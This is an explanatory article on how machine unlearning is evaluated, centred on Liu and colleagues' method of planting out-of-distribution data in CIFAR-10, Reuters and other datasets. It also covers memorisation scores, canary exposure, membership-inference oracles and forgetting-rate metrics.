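# Testing machine unlearning by planting out-of-distribution data in the training set

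## What unlearning should remove, and what unintended memorisation is

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it, using less computation than retraining would. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), privacy law motivated most of the early work, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

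Suppose a company trains an image classifier to sort pictures into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, partly on pictures that its users upload. One user uploads a photo of a hospital letter by mistake, and it enters the training set unchecked, with the label "truck". The photo has nothing to do with telling cats from trucks, yet the network may well have fitted it. If the user asks the company to remove it, deleting the file does not remove whatever the model's weights retain from it. *Learn to Forget* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents an unlearning method mainly for cases like this, in which users inadvertently upload sensitive data that lies outside the task. Such data is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it does not come from the distribution the model should learn.

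An experimenter can also create this situation on purpose, for example by planting photographs from STL-10 in a training set made from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. If the model memorises the planted pictures, the experimenter knows what an unlearning method should remove and can check whether it does.

### Unlearning as closeness to retraining

The training examples to be removed form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. One sure way to remove the forget set's influence is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Because this retrained model was not trained on the hospital letter, it serves as the reference for judging whether unlearning succeeded. Unlearning is meant to avoid the computation that retraining requires.

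Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one weight by weight would be pointless, because training involves chance. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. The formal definition therefore compares distributions. Retraining many times on the retain set gives one distribution of models. Training on everything and then unlearning, many times over, gives another. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models:

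Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

The form comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the output of an algorithm. For any property a finished model might have, such as labelling the hospital letter "truck" with more than 90% confidence, ε limits the factor by which the probability of that property may differ between the two procedures. δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 2.7, so a property found in 1% of retrained models may appear in at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical, which researchers call exact unlearning.

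Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) write in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* that the only known exact methods for neural networks involve retraining, at best retraining only the models in a group that used the deleted data. Other methods are approximate, and their ε and δ are generally unknown. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, found a way to bound ε from below. Their auditor picks about half of a pool of candidate batches at random, trains a model on these batches and the retain set, unlearns the batches, and then guesses from the unlearned model which ones it had picked. Guessing reliably better than chance gives a lower bound on ε.

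On CIFAR-100 (a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10) and on Shakespeare's text, methods with a proven guarantee had very small floors. Methods without one, such as further training on the retain set or deliberately raising the model's error on the forget set, often had floors above 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, a guarantee at that level would rule out practically nothing. The audit models a strong adversary, because it gives its guesser a lot of information, including the starting weights and the order of the training data, but the definition covers adversaries of any strength.

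*Position* (2026), a critique of how loosely language model researchers use the word "unlearning", applies the same criterion that unlearning must remove the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the standard. This means removing the influence of the particular photo, not of everything that resembles it. Triantafillou and colleagues would rather call this narrower goal "untraining".

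### Why ordinary examples make a weak test

A model that has perfectly unlearned an example may still classify it correctly. If a training set contains thousands of cats, a model retrained without one ordinary cat photo will almost certainly still label that photo "cat", because it has learned enough from the others. An unlearning method that made the original model misclassify the photo would make it less like the retrained model. Unlearning should remove only what the model learned about the photo that it could not have learned from the rest of the training set, which in this case is almost nothing.

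Barely memorised examples leave hardly anything to test. Zhao and colleagues point out that the original model already behaves like the retrained one on such examples, so doing nothing may be good enough. They ranked the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by how strongly a model memorises them and built separate forget sets from the bottom 3,000 and the top 3,000. They then compared each model's accuracy on the forget, retain and test data with the retrained model's. The original model, with no unlearning, did well by this standard on the bottom group and very poorly on the top group. The vast majority of training examples are barely memorised, so a forget set drawn at random consists largely of pictures on which a method that does not work can still score well.

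### The memorisation score

The ranking used a measure that Feldman (2019) introduced in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* For a training algorithm A, a training set D and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[model trained on D predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[model trained on D without i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". Suppose 98 of 100 models trained with this picture classify it as a chair. Only 2 of 100 models trained without it do so, because the rest of the data supports the label "cat". The score is then 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. For an ordinary, correctly labelled picture of a cat, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.97, which gives a score of 0.02. Feldman treats a label as memorised when the score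 exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

The second term is the retrained model's behaviour when the forget set holds one example. The score therefore measures how far an unlearning method has to move the model's prediction. With a larger forget set, individual scores track the required change less closely. If the training set held two identical copies of the mislabelled cat, each might score near zero because the other copy would still be in the training set, but removing both would change the prediction completely.

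Computing the score directly is impractical for most datasets. With 50,000 examples, leaving out each one in turn and repeating each run often enough to average out chance would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, using a random 70% of the data for each model. Each example is in some of the subsets and missing from the rest, so the same models can be used to estimate every example's score. About 32% of the ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. Pictures with high scores were a mixture of mislabelled examples, outliers and merely unusual pictures, while those with low scores looked typical of their class.

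The memorised examples were also useful. Removing them from ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for removing the same number at random. Feldman had already offered an explanation. Real data has a long tail of rare kinds of picture, and a training set may contain only one example of many of them. A learning algorithm cannot determine from one example whether more pictures of that kind will appear or whether it is a one-off, so it can only do well on the rare kinds by memorising the one-offs too.

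A high score therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. An odd-looking bird may score as high as the hospital letter and still help the classifier with similar birds later, whereas the letter may help with nothing.

### Unintended memorisation and *The Secret Sharer*

Under the definition in *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), unintended memorisation occurs when a trained network may reveal that its training set contained OOD data, meaning data that has no bearing on the task and cannot help the model's accuracy. Restricting the definition to OOD data makes it possible to distinguish unintended memorisation from learning. A language model that retains a common English phrase may just be learning English, but a random number contains nothing to learn, so any trace of it is unintended memorisation. Experimenters can also generate random numbers at will. *The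 Secret Sharer* calls the sequences inserted into the training data canaries, after the canary in a coal mine.

Their first experiment used the Penn Treebank, 5 MB of text from financial news articles. They added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and trained a network to predict the combined text one character at a time. The network was a small two-layer LSTM (a type that reads a sequence in order and keeps a memory of what came before) with about 600,000 parameters. They stopped training when the error on held-out text reached its minimum, before any overtraining. When they gave the network the words "My social security number is 078-" and let it continue with the most likely character at each step, it completed the number. In repeats of the experiment, the network could complete the number from its first two to four digits.

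The network's weights take up 2.4 MB and the Penn Treebank compresses to 1.7 MB, so the network could conceivably have stored the whole text. But rounding every weight to one of 256 values cut the storage to 0.6 MB, less than the compressed text needs, and the canary could still be extracted. The held-out error barely changed.

Overfitting does not explain the result either. In a run on 5% of the data, memorisation of the canary rose while the held-out error was still falling, and peaked at the tenth pass through the data, when that error was lowest. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not prevent memorisation. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) conclude more generally in their survey, *SoK*, that memorisation and overfitting are distinct, and that memorisation usually comes first.

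To measure the effect, the authors defined exposure. Take canaries of the form "The random number is" followed by nine digits. There are 10^9 of them, and the experimenter inserts one, chosen at random. The trained model assigns a probability to each of the 10^9 strings, and sorting them from the likeliest down gives the inserted canary a rank. Then:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

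When they inserted 281265017 into the Penn Treebank, it ranked first. Its exposure was therefore log₂(10^9) − log₂(1), or about 30, the highest possible value. At rank 1,000, its exposure would have been about 20. A canary in the middle of the list, which is about as likely under the model as a typical string, has an exposure of 1. Each further point halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model needs to find the secret. The second-ranked string differed from the canary by one digit, and its probability under the model was about fifteen times lower.

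The comparison with other random strings is essential because a string's raw probability doesn't show whether the model has memorised it. Any decent language model assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to a string of unrelated words, whichever of the two it has trained on. The baseline comes from strings that the experimenter could have inserted but didn't. It serves roughly the same purpose as the second term in Feldman's score, but doesn't require training more models.

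For canaries with about 2^30 possible values, attempts to extract the secret always succeeded when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never succeeded when it was below 31. Ranking every candidate is slow, so exposure was estimated by fitting a curve to the model's probabilities, and such estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum. Differentially private training, which caps each example's effect on the weights and adds noise, reduced exposure from 31 to between 1 and 4 but increased test error.

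Planting a canary does not guarantee that a model memorises it. In Smart Compose, the Google system that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, canaries that made up about one in a billion training sequences showed no measurable memorisation, and one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. Artificial secrets might also behave differently from real ones, so Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees, with nothing planted. They extracted three of the ten social security and credit card numbers that they list from those emails. This is decent evidence that memorisation is not an artefact of planting, though canaries are still not typical examples. They recommend highly OOD canaries for estimating the worst case, and in-distribution ones for something closer to the average.

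Image classifiers can also memorise a feature that appears in only one training example. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, imagine a set of X-rays from which a hospital has failed to remove one patient's name. To simulate this, they added a 5 × 5 pixel letter to the corner of one training image, and found that networks could memorise the letter before they began to overfit. The effect was modest even in one of the clearest CIFAR-10 cases, where adding the letter to images of the relevant class gave an average confidence of 0.72 in that class, against 0.66 for a random patch. The networks showed no sign of memorising some letters, and results varied with the random seed.

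Later work extends the term "unintended memorisation" beyond OOD data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as any information that a model holds about its specific dataset, as opposed to the process that generated the data. The paper measures it by compression, as the number of bits that the trained model saves in encoding a text beyond what a general reference model already saves. By this definition, a model can unintentionally memorise an ordinary sentence, and GPT-type models have room for about 3.6 bits per parameter. Liu and colleagues, whose method is for photos like the hospital letter, use the term in the older, narrower sense.

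### Membership inference

Exposure needs a model that assigns probabilities to whole strings, and the memorisation score needs many extra models. Membership inference is the simpler task of deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that an outsider who sees only a model's outputs can often do this, because models tend to behave differently on data they have trained on. The outsider trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target. Since the outsider knows what data went into each shadow model, they can label its outputs "member" or "non-member" and use them to train a classifier that tells the two apart. Unlearning researchers call such a classifier a membership oracle. The attack had a median accuracy of 94% against models of shopping records built with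 Google's commercial service.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) treats the question as a choice between the two worlds of Feldman's score, one in which the model trained on the example and one in which it did not. Its attack, LiRA, uses shadow models to estimate how the model's error on the example is distributed in each world, then tests which distribution fits the observed error better. The two distributions overlap less when the example is strongly memorised. If it is barely memorised, the attack can do little better than chance. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regarded LiRA as the best attack of its kind at very low false-alarm rates.

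Average accuracy can hide this. A crude attack that classifies every low-error example as a training-set member was right 60% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of examples with the lowest error, where its predictions should have been most reliable.

The attack can test unlearning. A method passes if the attacker cannot tell forgotten examples from examples the model never saw. Liu and colleagues base their definition of unlearning on the attack. They call unlearning perfect when an ideal oracle classifies every forgotten example as a member of the training set before unlearning and a non-member afterwards, while the model's outputs on all retained examples stay exactly the same.

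This definition differs from closeness to retraining, because a retrained model will usually give slightly different outputs on the retain set and so fail the second condition. The first condition makes little sense for the ordinary cat photo, whose presence in the training set hardly shows in the original model's outputs. The two definitions agree much more closely for a memorised photo of a hospital letter, since the original model's outputs reveal that the photo was in the training set and a retrained model's do not.

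## How out-of-distribution data is planted

In *Learn to Forget* (2020; a later version is subtitled *Machine Unlearning via Neuron Masking*), Liu and colleagues needed models that had memorised something like the hospital letter so that they could test their unlearning method, Forsaken. They added a small number of items from elsewhere to standard datasets, gave these items labels that the model already used, and trained on the mixture. The added items then served as the forget set.

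### Three recipes

Liu and colleagues borrowed three ways of choosing the items from research on detecting OOD inputs.

One method simulates a user who contributes a picture that fits the task but has the wrong label. The pictures come from STL-10, which, like CIFAR-10, consists of photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. For example, the CIFAR-10 training set might include an STL-10 photograph of a bird labeled "truck".

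Another method takes items from a different task. CIFAR-10, for example, has no class for clothing, so a photograph of a skirt has no correct label there. The experimenters add it to the training set with an arbitrary label such as "bird".

The remaining method uses only one dataset. The experimenters hold back some of its classes, train the model to recognise the rest, and plant items from the held-out classes with random labels. Reuters (35-11) splits Reuters, a collection of news stories on 46 topics, into 35 topics to learn and 11 to plant from. News (15-5) splits the 20 discussion groups in Twenty Newsgroups into 15 to learn and 5 to plant from.

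These recipes produce six pairings:

| Training set | Source of planted items | Recipe | Network and number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Same task, wrong label | VGG-16, 14.77 million |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Different task | VGG-16, 14.77 million |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Different task | VGG-16, 14.77 million |
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews | Different task | Convolutional, 2.62 million |
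| Reuters, 35 topics | Reuters, the other 11 topics | Held-out classes | Fully connected, 5.26 million |
| News, 15 groups | News, the other 5 groups | Held-out classes | Convolutional, 0.25 million |

VGG-16 is a standard image-recognition network with 16 layers of weights. The skirts appear to come from Tiny ImageNet, though Liu and colleagues call the source "TinyImage". A footnote in *Learn to Forget* links to Tiny ImageNet, and the paper lists 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, which matches the description of Tiny ImageNet's training set by Zhao and colleagues. The name "TinyImage" could be confused with Tiny Images, a different dataset. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Tiny Images contains 80 million small pictures from the web and CIFAR-10 is a subset of it, so pictures planted from Tiny Images would come from CIFAR-10's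 own source.

Planted items come in groups of 50 that share a label. To plant 100 pictures from Tiny ImageNet in CIFAR-10, for example, the experimenters might pick 50 skirts and 50 swimsuits, then label one group "bird" and the other "truck". The default forget set has 200 items, or four groups. Liu and colleagues do not state how many planted items a model trains on in total. But in their example they plant as many items as they later unlearn, so a model with the default forget set probably trained on exactly 200 planted items.

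The experimenters split each dataset at random into two halves, one for the model under test and one for the shadow model required for their membership oracle. If the model under test gets about 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the 200 planted pictures make up about 0.8% of its training data. Each of the four affected labels would have roughly 2,500 genuine pictures and 50 planted ones.

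The training conditions favour memorisation. The CIFAR-10 network goes through its training data 20 times. Without planted pictures, it labelled 99.99% of its training pictures correctly but only 77.98% of the test pictures, so a lot of what it learned did not carry over to new pictures.

Planting in groups affects what the network learns. The network can only memorise a single skirt labelled "bird", but from fifty of them it can learn that skirts count as birds, and it might then give that label to a skirt it has never seen. Each planted skirt could then have a memorisation score near zero, like the duplicated cat picture.

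The test is still meaningful, because unlearning has to remove all 50 pictures at once, and there is no particular reason for a model retrained without any of them to favour "bird". However, the group differs from the random numbers in *The Secret Sharer*, which contain no pattern to learn. Giving each planted picture its own random label would make the pictures more like those canaries. Testing the network on skirts it never trained on would show how far it had learned a general rule.

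### Reasons for planting

Planting out-of-distribution data gives the researcher a good idea of what the model could have learned about the forget set from the rest of the training data. For example, if images of skirts labelled "bird" are planted in CIFAR-10, a network can't learn from the original images that skirts are birds. A network trained without the skirts must still choose one of ten labels for them, and will sometimes choose "bird". But if a network labels nearly all the planted skirts "bird", the planting is almost certainly the reason.

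The retrained model used for comparison is also easy to obtain, because it is trained only on the retain set, which is the original dataset or the half of it that the experimenter uses. A basic planting experiment needs only two models, one trained with the planted data and one without it, whereas Feldman and Zhang trained thousands to find strongly memorised examples in ordinary data.

Planting should also make accuracy easier to interpret. Many naturally memorised examples are useful, so a fall in accuracy after unlearning them could be a correct result of removing them or a sign of damage to the rest of the model. A planted picture of a skirt labelled "bird" should not help the model recognise real birds, so if unlearning it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, the method has probably removed something it should have left alone.

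The last reason is realism. Like the hospital letter, a planted image of a skirt has nothing to do with the task and has a meaningless label. But a person who uploads a hospital letter by accident usually uploads one, not fifty similar ones with the same label.

Planting is an established technique in privacy research. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, researchers typically audit differential privacy by planting canaries in one of two otherwise identical datasets, training a model on each, and measuring how well they can tell the models apart. Early audits needed many training runs, while newer ones plant many independent canaries and test them together in a single run.

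Sarmasarkar and colleagues applied the idea of testing many canaries jointly to unlearning, but their auditor tries to detect batches drawn from the ordinary training data. This choice is legitimate because a formal unlearning guarantee has to hold for every possible forget set, and it avoids the question of whether planted items behave like real ones. However, ordinary batches may leave weaker traces than well-chosen outliers would, so the audit might miss a failure.

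### How far the planted data is from the task

Most STL-10 pictures show the same kinds of thing as CIFAR-10 pictures. Krizhevsky lists CIFAR-10's classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) notes that STL-10 shares nine of these and has monkeys instead of frogs. The photographs differ between the two datasets, as does their quality. STL-10 pictures measure 96 × 96 pixels, so Liu and colleagues use them at CIFAR-10's size of 32 × 32.

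Other fields treat CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as similar datasets. Domain adaptation researchers, who study how to make a model work on data from a somewhat different source, use the pair as a standard test. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019) describes the objects in STL-10 as "only slightly different from CIFAR-10". *Humble your Overconfident Networks* tests VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against several datasets. It lists SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, among its OOD tasks, but puts STL-10 in a separate experiment on transfer to a semantically similar distribution.

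CIFAR-10 and STL-10 overlap measurably. In *Contrastively Smoothed Class Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019), a network trained on CIFAR-10 without adaptation correctly labelled 77.0% of STL-10 pictures in the nine classes the sets share, where random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The best adaptation method raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, so the two sets are not interchangeable.

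A correctly labelled bird from STL-10 would be a reasonable extra training example for a CIFAR-10 classifier. If the bird is planted as a "truck", it is unusual mostly because of the wrong label. The test is then nearly the same as relabelling one of CIFAR-10's own birds, which other researchers use as a separate unlearning test. The pairing also fits poorly with the definition of unintended memorisation in *The Secret Sharer*, which concerns data irrelevant to the learning task, because a picture of a bird is clearly relevant to recognising birds.

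This affects what successful unlearning looks like. An unlearned model should label most of the STL-10 birds "bird", for the same reason that it should still recognise the ordinary cat photo. A skirt, however, has no correct label for the model to return to. The retrained model will assign it some label for reasons that have little to do with skirts, and an unlearning method can at best imitate that behaviour.

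The wrong labels on STL-10 pictures also seem harder to learn. Liu and colleagues report that before unlearning, the networks "correctly identified" 181 out of 200 planted Tiny ImageNet pictures in CIFAR-10, but only 120 for the STL-10 pictures. For a skirt, "correctly identified" can only mean that the network gave it the planted label. The STL-10 count is probably lower because a network has to make an exception to what it learns from thousands of genuine birds to label one particular bird a truck. The label on a skirt conflicts less with the rest of CIFAR-10.

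The label "out-of-distribution" therefore fits the pairing of CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet much better, at least when the planted pictures show skirts and swimsuits. Liu and colleagues also allow pictures from any other Tiny ImageNet class, and a class that resembles one in CIFAR-10 would bring back the same overlap.

The text pairings vary too. Liu and colleagues describe film reviews and customer reviews as completely different tasks, but they classify both as sentiment analysis, and both datasets have two classes. A model that can tell a favourable film review from an unfavourable one has learned much that applies to reviews of other products. With only two labels, a random label is also right about half the time, so some of the planted reviews may have been correctly labelled examples of nearly the same task.

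The held-out classes lie in between. A Reuters story on one of the 11 held-out topics has no correct label among the other 35, just as a skirt has none in CIFAR-10. But it comes from the same source as the rest of the training data and shares its style and much of its vocabulary.

### The effect on test accuracy

If planted data were irrelevant and harmless, a network trained with it would do as well on the test set as one trained without it. In the later version of *Learn to Forget*, accuracy was lower with planted data in all six pairings:

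| Pairing | Test accuracy without planted data | Test accuracy with planted data | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 77.98% | 72.72% | −5.26 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 77.98% | 76.92% | −1.06 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 50.74% | 47.89% | −2.85 |
| IMDB and customer reviews | 85.70% | 85.34% | −0.36 |
| Reuters (35-11) | 79.91% | 77.89% | −2.02 |
| News (15-5) | 64.93% | 61.57% | −3.36 |

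An earlier version has the figures for three pairings, including both CIFAR-10 ones, in the opposite columns, so planting appears to improve accuracy. The later arrangement makes more sense because both CIFAR-10 pairings have the same clean training data. Their accuracy without planted data should therefore match, and it does so only in the later version.

The fall of more than five points with STL-10 is surprisingly large for 200 pictures. Wrong labels can do harm because they teach the network something false about birds or trucks. But in another experiment in the same paper, flipping between 2% and 10% of the labels introduced more wrong labels than the planting did and lowered accuracy by only about 1%.

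Accuracy on the training data suggests a different cause, that the network with planted STL-10 pictures had not finished fitting its data. It labelled only 96.15% of its roughly 25,000 training pictures correctly, compared with 99.99% for the clean network. At most 80 of its more than 900 errors were planted pictures that did not take their assigned label, so most were ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Liu and colleagues average their results over ten trials, so a few badly trained networks could have lowered both the training and the test accuracy. Poor training would also help to explain why so few of the STL-10 pictures took their planted label.

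The 2.85-point fall in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is hard to attribute to the planted pictures alone. If the 200 pictures carry four labels, the affected classes make up only 4% of the test set. A network with about 50% accuracy would lose only about two points if it failed on every picture in those classes. The planted pictures might also have caused errors in other classes, but variation between training runs probably explains part of the difference.

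In the Reuters and News pairings, the planted texts are a much larger share of the data. Halving these datasets leaves fewer than 5,000 training texts for each model, even before the experimenters set aside the held-out classes, so 200 planted texts make up more than 4% of the total. This makes a fall of two or three points less surprising. The IMDB model trains on more reviews, and its planted reviews are closer to the task, which fits with its very small fall.

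Liu and colleagues also ran a larger experiment in which 90 classes of Tiny ImageNet formed the task and the remaining classes supplied the planted pictures. When they retrained the network without the 200 planted pictures, its test accuracy rose by 2.06 points. Like most results in the table, this suggests that planted data does some harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even a modest effect on accuracy matters for judging unlearning methods. If the retrained network gains two points, a method that leaves accuracy unchanged falls two points short of the reference, though it would look ideal under the usual reasoning that unlearning planted data should not reduce accuracy. With the STL-10 figures taken at face value, the shortfall would be more than five points. The fair comparison is with the accuracy of the clean network, which takes little compute to train when the out-of-distribution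 data is planted.

### Forget sets in later work

Few later unlearning papers seem to have adopted these recipes. Recent work uses many of the same datasets but usually draws the forget set from the benchmark's own training data. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) removes either one whole class or about 10% of the training pictures, chosen at random, from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues mostly used Tiny ImageNet as a source of foreign pictures, but *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) uses it as a benchmark, where the methods have to forget one or 20 of its 200 classes at a time.

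Neither a random selection of training examples nor a whole class resembles a stray photo as a forget set. A random selection consists largely of barely memorised examples, which make a weak test. Removing a whole class requires a large change in the model's behaviour, but the model was supposed to learn that class.

*Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) looks for outliers already in the data instead of planting them. It applies an isolation forest to the house numbers in SVHN. This algorithm flags points that random splits quickly separate from the rest of the data. The 587 pictures the algorithm flagged, about 1% of the 58,606 in the training set, became the forget set. This avoids artificial outliers, but a network doesn't necessarily memorise an unusual picture. An isolation forest that examines only the pictures would also miss an ordinary-looking "3" labelled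 "8", which a network may well have had to memorise.

Planting is still used for other purposes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) plants mislabelled pictures, called canaries, to audit defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. The auditor gives some training pictures wrong labels without changing the pictures, and keeps no correctly labelled copies in the training set. The canaries are few so that they do not interfere with the main task. After training, the auditor checks which canaries the model has learned and uses only those in the audit. That rule would have excluded 80 of the 200 STL-10 pictures from the test before unlearning began.

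## How memorisation and forgetting are scored

After training a network on ordinary and planted pictures, an experimenter has to find out which planted pictures it memorised and which still leave a trace after unlearning. Exposure does not work for image classifiers, so Liu and colleagues use a membership oracle, which classifies each planted picture as a member or non-member of the training set before and after unlearning. The score depends on how many classifications change.

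### The membership oracle

The oracle's input is a confidence vector. For CIFAR-10, this is the list of ten probabilities, adding up to 1, that the network assigns to the ten classes. Networks tend to be more confident on pictures they trained on, so a cat from the training set might get 99.9% for "cat" where a new cat gets 85%. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves, and train the network under test on one half plus the planted pictures.
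2. Train a shadow model, with the same architecture and settings, on the other half.
3. Run the shadow model on pictures from its own training set and on pictures it did not train on. Label the resulting confidence vectors "member" and "non-member".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of vector apart. Liu and colleagues got the best results with XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees.
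5. Run the network under test on the planted pictures and pass its confidence vectors to the classifier. Do this again after unlearning.

Shokri and colleagues used several shadow models and a separate classifier for each class. Liu and colleagues follow a later design that needs less computation, with one shadow model and one classifier. Their classifier receives only the confidence vector, so it has no information about which label the experimenters gave a planted picture.

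### The forgetting rate

The forgetting rate is the net number of pictures that turn from "member" to "non-member", as a share of those that the oracle classified as members to begin with:

FR = (AF − BF) / BT

The forgetting rate is (AF − BF) / BT. BT and BF are the numbers of forget-set images that the oracle classifies as members (true) and non-members (false) before unlearning, and AF is the number it classifies as non-members afterwards. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants to withdraw 100 images, of which the oracle classifies 90 as members and 10 as non-members before unlearning. Afterwards it classifies 90 as non-members, so the forgetting rate is (90 − 10) / 90, or 89%. The rate is 0% if the number of non-members does not change and negative if it falls.

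The rate is a net figure, so it does not show how many images changed in each direction. If 85 images in this example became non-members and 5 became members, the rate would still be 89%.

For the 200 STL-10 pictures planted in CIFAR-10, BT was 168 and BF was 32. The reported forgetting rates make it possible to work out how many pictures the oracle still classified as members afterwards:

| | Members | Non-members | Forgetting rate |
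|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 168 | 32 | |
| After retraining without the planted pictures | 11 | 189 | 93.45% |
| After Forsaken | 4 | 196 | 97.62% |

For retraining, 93.45% of 168 is 157, and adding the original 32 gives 189 non-members. The other 11 pictures must be wrongly classed as members, because the retrained network did not train on any STL-10 pictures but is confident enough about these to look as if it had. Liu and colleagues similarly explain that a network can generalise well enough to identify some of the removed data with high confidence.

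A forgetting rate of 100% is therefore the wrong target. To reach it, a method would have to make the network less confident about those 11 pictures than a network that never trained on them. Matching the retrained network here means a forgetting rate of about 93%. Forsaken overshoots this by seven pictures, which counts slightly against it by the retraining standard, although Liu and colleagues present the result as better than retraining.

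Small differences between forgetting rates also mean little because the counts are so low. With CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, BT was only 117, so the difference between retraining's 96.58% and Forsaken's 95.73% amounts to one image.

The forgetting rate covers only the forget set. A method that made the network unsure about everything would score very well on it, so Liu and colleagues add a catastrophic forgetting rate for the training data that the network should keep:

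CFR = (BT.Train − AT.Train) / BT.Train

BT.Train and AT.Train are the numbers of ordinary training pictures that the oracle classifies as members before and after unlearning. A good method should have a high forgetting rate and a low catastrophic forgetting rate. In the STL-10 pairing, Forsaken's catastrophic forgetting rate was 13.42%. The oracle recognised 87.74% of ordinary training pictures before unlearning, so if the network trained on 25,000 of them, the oracle stopped classifying about 2,900 as members after Forsaken unlearned 200 pictures. The network may still label most of these 2,900 correctly, since the oracle responds to confidence. Liu and colleagues do not give a catastrophic forgetting rate for full retraining, so it is unclear how far 13.42% is from ideal.

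### The oracle and the planted labels disagree

Whether the network gives a planted item its planted label is a second sign of memorisation, and it often disagrees with the oracle. Both counts below are out of 200 planted items, before unlearning:

| Pairing | Classified as members | Given their planted label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 168 | 120 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 176 | 181 | 5 |
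| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 117 | 155 | 38 |
| IMDB and customer reviews | 195 | 185 | 10 |
| Reuters (35-11) | 192 | 146 | 46 |
| News (15-5) | 162 | 154 | 8 |

The difference is the minimum number of items on which the two signs disagree. The actual number may be higher, but Liu and colleagues report only totals.

The oracle classified at least 48 STL-10 pictures as members even though the network did not give them their planted label. One possible reason is that the oracle does not use the planted label. If a network has learned what birds look like from CIFAR-10 and confidently labels a planted bird "bird", the oracle may classify the picture as a member although the network never learned the planted label, "truck". This can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained network should also recognise many of those birds, yet the oracle classified only 11 of the 200 pictures as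 members after retraining.

With CIFAR-100, the disagreement is in the opposite direction. The network gave at least 38 pictures their planted label, but they looked like non-members, so the forgetting rate counts them as never memorised. Even if all of them kept that label after unlearning, the score would not change. Reporting how many pictures keep their planted label after unlearning, next to the same count for the retrained network, would reveal this.

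### Calibration on unusual data

The oracle's classifier learns to recognise members mainly from ordinary data, but the experimenter applies it to unusual data. If a network is less confident about STL-10 pictures just because they are unfamiliar, the oracle will tend to classify them as non-members, whether or not the network trained on them. If the network is overconfident about unfamiliar pictures, the oracle will tend to classify them as members, even if the network never trained on them.

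Liu and colleagues do not report how often their oracle raises false alarms on ordinary pictures, but the rate can be estimated from its recall and precision. For the STL-10 pairing, the oracle correctly classified 87.74% of members (recall), and 82.17% of the pictures it classified as members really were members (precision). Both figures come from the whole training and test sets, not from the planted pictures.

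If the evaluation used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the oracle would flag 877 of the members. It would also have to flag about 190 non-members, a false-alarm rate of 19%, for members to make up 82.17% of all flagged pictures. Using the reported accuracy of 83.48% instead of assuming equal groups gives a rate of about 21%. At these rates, the oracle would flag roughly 40 of 200 ordinary pictures as members although the network had not trained on them. It flagged 11 of the STL-10 pictures.

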